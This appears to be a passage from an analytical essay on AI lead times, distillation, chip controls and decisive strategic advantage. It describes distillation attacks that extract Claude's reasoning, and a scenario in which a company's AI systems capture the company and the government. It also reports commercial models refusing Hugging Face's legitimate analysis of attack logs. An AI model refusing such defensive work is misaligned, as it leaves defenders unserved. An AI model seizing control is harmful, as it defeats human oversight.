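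Finally, a person who downloads an open-weight model may be unable to run it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla lists for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people can rent access from a company that has the hardware, but that company can then monitor them or cut them off. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open and closed models were about three points apart, but the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

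## Why AI advances spread, and what slows them

To catch up, a follower has to find out that an advance exists, work out how to reproduce it, and have the chips and staff to do so. Followers have usually managed this within months. Leading companies are now trying to make it harder, and the US government is helping them.

### How an advance gets out

AI advances used to spread mainly through publication. In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and within a year OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it. Leading companies now reveal much less. When OpenAI (2024) released o1, its first reasoning model, it summed up the training method as "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought". *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 news report on two of Anthropic's models, lists their size, design,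 training data and methods as undisclosed. Chinese developers still publish a good deal, so some methods now spread from followers to leaders.

Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them, including which approaches failed. California, where most of the leading companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on o1, including Trapit Bansal and Shengjia Zhao, and made Zhao chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. About nine months later Meta released Muse Spark, which was two months behind the leaders. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so nobody can say how much the new staff contributed.

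Even when an announcement doesn't explain how a result was achieved, rivals learn that it is possible. Before o1, a laboratory that spent heavily on training models to reason risked getting nothing for its money. OpenAI removed much of that risk by publishing graphs showing that o1's results kept improving with longer training and longer thinking. Alibaba and Google both released reasoning models before the end of 2024.

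Some rivals may have been close already. *o1* (2024) describes a related result that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. A small model given more computing power while it answered could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model could sometimes solve. Independent discovery is hard to prove in such a crowded field, but several groups were working in the same direction.

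Theft is harder to document because successful thieves stay hidden. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, he had permission to see what he took. Ding took designs rather than model weights, and no public case shows a foreign state stealing a leading model's weights.

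A developer that releases a model's weights gives away the finished model. DeepSeek did this with R1, its first major reasoning model, and also released six smaller models that had learned from it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long developers waited between announcing a model and publishing its weights. OpenAI waited 264 days with the largest version of GPT-2, DeepSeek published R1's weights immediately, and Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3. Weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted the weights online.

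### Copying a model through its answers

The most disputed channel is distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Distillation can start very soon after a release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, but resellers do. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that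 foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations with the models. These conversations come from legitimate accounts, so blocking suspicious accounts doesn't prevent this.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further than Anthropic. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and accuses DeepSeek of using it to train R1 and the earlier model V3. When DeepSeek's researchers published the R1 work in *Nature* in 2025, they denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but accepted that V3 had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web.

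The public evidence shows that a lot of copying took place, but not how much it helped. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) makes this point about the accusations from both Anthropic and U.S. agencies. The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is especially unclear. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims in July, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September.

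DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were small compared with its pre-training data. Even if each ran to 10,000 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about a ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would matter a great deal at that stage. Distillation therefore probably saves followers a lot of work in post-training, though they still have to build a strong base model themselves.

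American companies may also train their models on data generated by other companies' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model.

### From the first reasoning results to R1

The history of reasoning models shows several of these channels at work on one breakthrough.

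| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI gets its first convincing results | about −440 |
| July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng founds DeepSeek | |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q*, an OpenAI project that later led to o1 | |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, the training algorithm it later used for R1 | |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
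| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 on its website | 69 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 84 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its weights | 130 |

If "mid-2023" means 1 July, OpenAI had the advance for 439 days before releasing it, and DeepSeek published R1 as a free download 130 days after that. The 439 days made up more than three quarters of the time between the first results and R1.

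This weakens the claim that breakthroughs spread quickly. The 130 days show that rivals can soon copy a product they can use and study, but not that they can copy an advance its developer uses only internally. Christiano and Hanson's argument relies on rivals being able to see an advance once somebody uses it, and they would see much less if a company kept a new method for its own research.

However, OpenAI did not have a useful 14-month lead for that whole time. Pachocki describes the 2023 results as giving OpenAI confidence that it could scale up the method, so it still had a lot of work to do. Some rivals also could not have used the method in 2023. DeepSeek barely existed then, and it built R1 on V3, which it finished only in December 2024. If OpenAI had published everything immediately, R1 would probably have taken far longer than 130 days to appear.

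OpenAI also didn't keep the secret completely. Within five months, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was excited about a model that could solve school mathematics problems, although Reuters couldn't explain how the model worked. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics seven months before OpenAI announced o1-preview, which helps explain how it released its own preview 69 days after the announcement.

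So a company could perhaps keep a major advance private for about a year, even while many outsiders are working on similar ideas. OpenAI had a reason to reveal this one because it wanted to sell it. A developer that gained more from using an advance in its own research than from selling it might wait longer.

Some methods become public much sooner. About a week after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Mint's *Caution* reported that the model used "recurrent depth", a way of reasoning without writing each step in human language. Outside researchers had published work on the idea in early 2025. A leak like this is less damaging because rivals mostly learn which of many public ideas the leader has got to work.

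### Knowing the method without having the chips

A follower that knows what the leader did may still lack the computing power to do it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate how much knowledge and computing power each matter. They collected the training compute of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

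They used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several causes, to divide each model's performance into five parts:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The "period" term covers methods the whole field learned over time, and the "developer" term covers a particular company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2.

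Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute. The best model in the first part of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B. The best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. The table compares the improvement between these two models with the change in the smallest models from major developers that could score 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing.

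| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods the field shared | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. For the small models, compute fell by a factor of 50, and better methods compensated for the reduction.

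Developers' own methods matter much more for small models. The two most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, each got about 61 times as much out of a given amount of compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, so some of its advantage came from outside the company. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. Even after the researchers allowed for developer and date, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

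These results are discouraging for a follower without enough chips. Everything the field learned between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A follower that knew all of it but had a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore still have done slightly worse than a developer with the leader's compute and the methods of early 2023. By the study's formula, a developer with GPT-4.5's methods would have scored about 71 per cent with a tenth of its compute and about 53 per cent with a hundredth, instead of 85 per cent.

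Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models, the biggest breakthrough of the period, out of their study because they had no data on how much computing power such models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor. They also relied on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models, but their main results held when they removed those estimates.

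Their method would also tend to miss temporary secrets, which matter most in a race. The developer term measures an advantage that lasts throughout the data. If a company were the only one with a valuable method for just a year, much of the benefit would be counted in the remainder, which accounts for 47 per cent of the variation across all 809 models. Temporary secrets could therefore play a large role at the frontier even if lasting ones play a small role.

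R1 shows how little compute a new method may need at first. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for V3 itself. Shortly afterwards, a group at Berkeley reproduced part of the effect in a small model, on a simple number game, for about $30. But before R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced o3, which used roughly ten times as much training compute as o1. A follower can therefore catch up soon after a breakthrough, while the new method is still cheap to use, and then fall behind as the leader scales it up.

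### What withholding delays

Companies try to slow rivals by hiding part of what a model does. OpenAI shows o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. Rivals have found partial workarounds. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot tried something similar. These reconstructions may differ from the model's actual reasoning but can still be useful for training.

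A company can also withhold a whole model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing its large increase in capabilities. Through *Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system.

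The restriction did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 the same month. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both models far exceeded the earlier trend, in which the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was still better at the hardest tasks. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the only model to complete a second simulation.

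On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards, to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). By August the open-weight GLM-5.3 had almost matched Mythos Preview on one test of attack skills. The lag was about four months, roughly the same as R1's after a fully public release. Restricting access does not seem to have lengthened the lag much, but two cases are very little evidence, and copiers could have used Fable 5 from June.

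Commey offers a general explanation. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something comparable. A rival that trains its own models is barely affected, while a developer that depends on distillation has to wait. Commey applies this to attackers and defenders of computer systems, and assumes that each has a constant yearly rate λ of finding a substitute. The chance of having found one after *t* years is then

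1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In the main example, λ, the yearly rate of finding a substitute for the model, is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute, so publishing the model at the start would have helped a larger share of the defenders. If defenders found substitutes faster than skilled attackers, publication would help a larger share of the attackers. Amateur attackers, who could hardly find a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of a release.

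Commey also calculates the chance that giving defenders early access works, meaning that they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's example value of 2.5 for μ, a two-month head start succeeds 32 per cent of the time and a one-year head start 70 per cent. If attackers needed only four months on average to find a substitute, about the time by which open models trail the frontier, the chance of success would not exceed 45 per cent, however long the head start.

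These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that keeping an AI model under the developer's control was best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent with a wider one, so the percentages are little evidence about the real world. Commey's model is more useful for showing what a company would need to know before claiming that withholding an AI model gains time.

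One incident fits Commey's concern about defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

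### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If Mertens and colleagues are right about compute, these controls should slow Chinese developers most at the frontier, where good methods can't make up for a shortage of chips. The controls should do much less to stop them from building smaller models that match the leaders' capabilities from a year or two earlier. Commey points out that the controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

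The controls have also been slow and inconsistent. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of rules. The US government banned the sale of H800s to China a year after those rules. In January 2026 it loosened its policy and began to review sales of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In May 2026 it confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to buy the most advanced chips anywhere in the world.

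DeepSeek's rise set off a debate over whether the controls had failed, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Anthropic argues that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, and that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. Both points are plausible, but together they make the controls hard to judge, because any failure to keep up can be credited to the controls and any success can be put down to copying. A fairer test would be whether the lag grows as the leaders' training runs get larger. The lag has stayed at a few months for three years, so the controls may have kept China from catching up, but they have not yet pushed it much further behind.

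### Older secrets

Companies found it hard to keep secrets long before AI. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals usually knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through channels such as suppliers, customers, patents, departing employees and conversations between engineers. News of OpenAI's reasoning project leaked faster than that, but the details took longer.

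A company can know how a product works and still be unable to make it. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators took, on average, about 70 per cent as long as the original inventors. If OpenAI took 439 days to get from its first results to o1-preview, DeepSeek's 130 days are only 30 per cent of that. Counted from February 2024, when DeepSeek published its training algorithm, the figure is about 80 per cent. AI may therefore be no easier to imitate than older technologies, and may only seem easier because the follower's early work goes unnoticed.

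One secret in the history of cryptography apparently never leaked. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he could not find a practical way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method the following year.

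GCHQ did not disclose its discoveries until 1997, long after others had made them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. A year later, three researchers at MIT found Cocks's method, now known as RSA. Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of about two years on Williamson's method and four on Cocks's, but the agency made little use of either because computers at the time were too slow.

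The lead might have been shorter if more people had been looking. Only a handful of academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas many thousands of researchers now work on AI, increasingly with help from AI models. But known secrets are a biased sample. GCHQ's discovery is famous because others repeated it and the agency eventually admitted to it. Any method that an intelligence agency or company has kept secret, and that nobody else has found, is missing from the record.

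## Whether a lead of a few months is enough to dominate

Followers usually match a leading AI model within months, but the leader could still dominate if a few months is long enough to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in 2019 that it might be. He assumed that Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more. By this he meant that the project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

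### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo argued that for much of history, a state could be thirty years ahead of its rivals in technology and still be unable to conquer them all, but that since the Industrial Revolution such a lead would have been enough. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made the steamships obsolete a decade or so later. He compared the gap to one in chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier.

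If technology advances ten times as fast, thirty years of progress takes three years, and at a hundred times it takes less than four months. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were already fairly common. A project might keep its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everybody else's. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but it had to guard secrets across a whole economy for decades, while an AI project would have to guard those of one organisation for a few years.

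Christiano objected that a project that hoarded everything would have nothing to trade. It would still need chips, energy and other people's private innovations, and in a booming economy the companies that traded would soon be far richer. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the boom and spend the money on a secret project. Another critic pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now sell the use of their best models in much the same way, which weakens Christiano's objection.

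Kokotajlo then found a mistake in his own argument that all his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times faster, a stock of secret ideas that once gave a three-year lead now gives a lead of less than four months.

Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between the cars shrinks a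 great deal. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo gave up the argument, but he still thought a single company could probably dominate if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo, however, had imagined a company capturing the US government from within, through lobbying and activism boosted by AI, rather than fighting it. He thought this would quite possibly happen after the company's own AI systems had captured the company.

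### What three months is worth

The highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lag puts a follower 3.5 points behind the leader. On a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, if the follower solved half of the puzzles, the leader would solve about 68 per cent. If progress ran ten times faster and the lag stayed at three months, the gap would be 35 points, which is about four fifths of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2. If the follower still solved half of the puzzles, the leader would then fail about one in 1,500.

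But the lag might not stay at three months. Suppose the leader's progress speeds up tenfold overnight, from 14 points a year to 140. The table shows where the leader and a follower that started three months behind would be a year later, under different assumptions about the follower.

| What the follower does | Gap after a year | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
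| Speeds up tenfold on the same day as the leader | 3.5 points | 9 days |
| Shares 126 of the leader's 140 points of progress and adds 12 of its own | 5.5 points | 2 weeks |
| Speeds up tenfold when its own models reach the level at which the leader's did | 35 points | 3 months |
| Never speeds up | 129.5 points | Over 9 years |

The results differ so much because they depend on what triggers the follower's acceleration. If the follower can rent the leader's models or copy its methods, it speeds up at about the same time as the leader, and the lead in time almost disappears. If it must first build equally good AI researchers itself, it speeds up three months after the leader, and by then it is 35 points behind. The second case is more likely if the leader keeps its best models for its own research.

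Even a 35-point gap is far smaller than the thirty-year lead Kokotajlo started from. At ten times the old pace, three months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress. For a three-month lead to equal thirty years, progress would have to be 120 times as fast as before. His thirty years also covered technology of every kind, including ships, factories and weapons, whereas the index covers only test scores. But nobody knows how large a gap in AI would let one side defeat the others, and it could be much less than thirty years.

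### How fast progress could become

The tenfold acceleration in that table is an assumption, and several researchers have tried to work out whether it could happen. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, sets out the model behind his forecast that AI will take three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. He measures progress in effective compute, which is the quality of training methods multiplied by the calculation a dollar buys and by the dollars spent on the largest training run.

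His best guess is that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible to him. If AI gave no help with research and investors kept spending more, he estimates that effective compute would roughly triple each year and the transition would take about eight years. A more careful version of the estimate, which adds bottlenecks, gives twelve years. When he lets AI take over a growing share of research, the estimate falls to five. He then runs the model many times with different assumptions, which gives the median of about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve years.

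Davidson models the most advanced training run in the world, not a contest between developers, but his figures imply how far a lag would set a follower back. A follower three months behind would have about 75 per cent of the leader's effective compute if the transition takes eight years, and less than half if it takes three. Davidson expects software research to go at least ten times faster once AI can do all cognitive work. Software quality was already doubling about once a year, so at ten doublings a year, a three-month lag would put the follower's software behind by a factor of nearly six. In principle, a follower with six times as many chips could make up for this.

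Davidson himself lists important limits of the model. It assumes that capability rises continuously with research effort, and it leaves out data and the delays between developing AI and using it. It also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving current methods, so it doesn't apply if AGI comes from a new method, as Byrnes expects.

Davidson later continued this work at Forethought, a research group. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth asked whether better software could keep speeding up software research without more chips. Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does rises in step with software efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. At an *r* of 1.2, close to Davidson's central estimate, each doubling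 takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer, so progress slows.

In a follow-up with Tom Houlden, Davidson estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates from current data that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters, himself included, may be underestimating it again. Researchers have to infer *r* from a period in which effort, chips and methods all grew together. This makes it hard to measure, so estimates on both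 sides of the threshold are plausible.

### Being behind and catching up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes a follower's lag from its catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. Catch-up time is usually longer than the lag because a follower makes some of its progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn and must rely more on its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

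With constant research speeds and no growth in computing power, the relation is

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from the leader has a *u* of 4, and its catch-up time is twice its lag. For a follower three months behind, that means six months. If it gets half of its progress from the leader, it needs just over four months, and if it gets none, it needs three.

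This suggests that a leader has more time than the follower's lag implies, either to work on safety or to exploit its position. But the twelve months in the main example is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan works backwards from that figure to conclude that the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured directly.

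Growth in computing power also shortens the catch-up time. Gan imagines that two countries agree to pause and one later secretly breaks the agreement. The gap between their models stays the same during the pause, but each new chip makes a secret programme faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at once, 8.6 if it started after a year, and 5.7 if it started after two. Each country therefore has to monitor the other more and more closely. With Gan's illustrative costs, monitoring stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 if it costs half as much.

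The leader has even less time when the rivals are more evenly matched. If a follower starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. It can cover the same ground faster because it has more chips than the leader had at that stage.

Gan's example also shows how much a short lag could matter late in takeoff. The leader takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and makes half of that progress in about the last three months. A rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

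A temporary lead isn't necessarily decisive, though. In one of Gan's cases, the follower secretly keeps working during a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, which has stopped. When the leader restarts, it passes the follower again and finishes first. The follower's lead matters only if the follower can do something valuable with it while it lasts.

### How much of the research AI already does

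OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether research is speeding up. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

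The agents' success rate doesn't measure how much they speed up research. If agents instantly did 46 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI's figures don't support even that speedup, because they cover only the tasks researchers handed over, and somebody has to check the results. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to take over nine tenths of the work, including the parts they now do worst.

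Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may also reflect what researchers chose to delegate. In interviews included in the article, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

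Computing power may become a tighter limit as agents do more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. A rival would need $2.4 million of AI a day to give a thousand researchers the median amount. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI names chips and tasks that are hard to automate as possible bottlenecks. A follower with the same agents as the leader may therefore be unable to run enough of them.

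METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring speed, and put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's conclusion that AI research by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. A general acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes unreleased models. That matters for followers because they can't rent those models.

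Other measures have moved less. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents reliably complete at work grew far more slowly between June and October than either extrapolations from METR's benchmark or the original *AI 2027* had predicted.

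Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's group also tested agents on open-ended research, which has no automatic way to check answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents struggled, though the group calls the findings tentative and plans to enlarge its small sample. The group expects AI to speed up narrow tasks, such as making models more efficient, but doesn't expect this to cause explosive progress.

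This evidence makes it plausible that one leading company could double its pace of progress. At that pace, a three-month lag would equal about 7 index points instead of 3.5. A tenfold acceleration would require much more automation than anyone has reported.

### Power through adoption

A country could have the best AI and still gain little from it for years. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through its whole economy, and that being first to invent them matters less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook it and Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. It trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, which mattered more than having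 a few brilliant scientists.

If Ding is right about AI, a lead of a few months hardly matters. Suppose one country gets a new kind of AI in January and takes ten years to spread it through its economy, while another gets it in April and takes nine. The second country finishes nine months earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that factories gained little from electricity when owners merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. Their argument is a good reason not to infer military strength from benchmark scores. The argument would be weaker if AI could redesign the factory as well as run it, which is why Christiano expects very powerful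 AI to be adopted quickly.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and argues that building it would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which would sometimes be unworkable.

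CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power: through economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. A loss of control could leave the first country to build AGI worse off than if it had come second. CNAS calls its analysis informed speculation, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong with a lead than for predicting what will. It also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the second country would still have time to act.

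### Uses that need little adoption

Some uses of AI, such as AI research, don't have to wait for an economy to reorganise. A laboratory can adopt its own model on the day training finishes. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 working days of work per researcher each day, about eleven times as much as in May. Adoption in AI research, which would do most to widen a lead, has therefore taken months rather than decades.

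Cyberattack is probably the clearest military example. An earlier report by CNAS (2025) notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in a war between a great power skilled in cyber operations and a digitally advanced state. It explains that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove this limit. An operation that needs 5,000 hours of work would take ten people about three months, while a thousand agents working at a human pace could finish it in five hours if the work could be divided that finely. Some parts couldn't be divided, such as waiting for a target to connect to a network. But an attacker needs only the model, enough chips and a way into the target's systems, and does not need to retrain an army or rebuild a factory.

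Defenders have more to do than attackers because they must install repairs on millions of machines, many of which can't be shut down for updates. Slow adoption therefore helps the attacker, which is the opposite of what Ding's argument implies for economic power. This is a serious objection to the idea that a short lead is harmless, and the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed that such abilities exist.

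The advantage would not last long, though. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to match the leading American cyber models in just under a year, if it has not done so already. GLM-5.3 came close on one test in about four months. A leader could use that time to repair its own systems, as Anthropic tried to do with its early-access programme, or to attack before its rival could respond in kind.

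An attack could do enormous damage without making the attacker dominant. A nuclear-armed state that lost its power grid and banks would still have its nuclear weapons, and might use them in response. To dominate such a state, the attacker would also have to disable those weapons, and be confident that it had found them all, before its lead ran out.

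## Whether companies or governments lead

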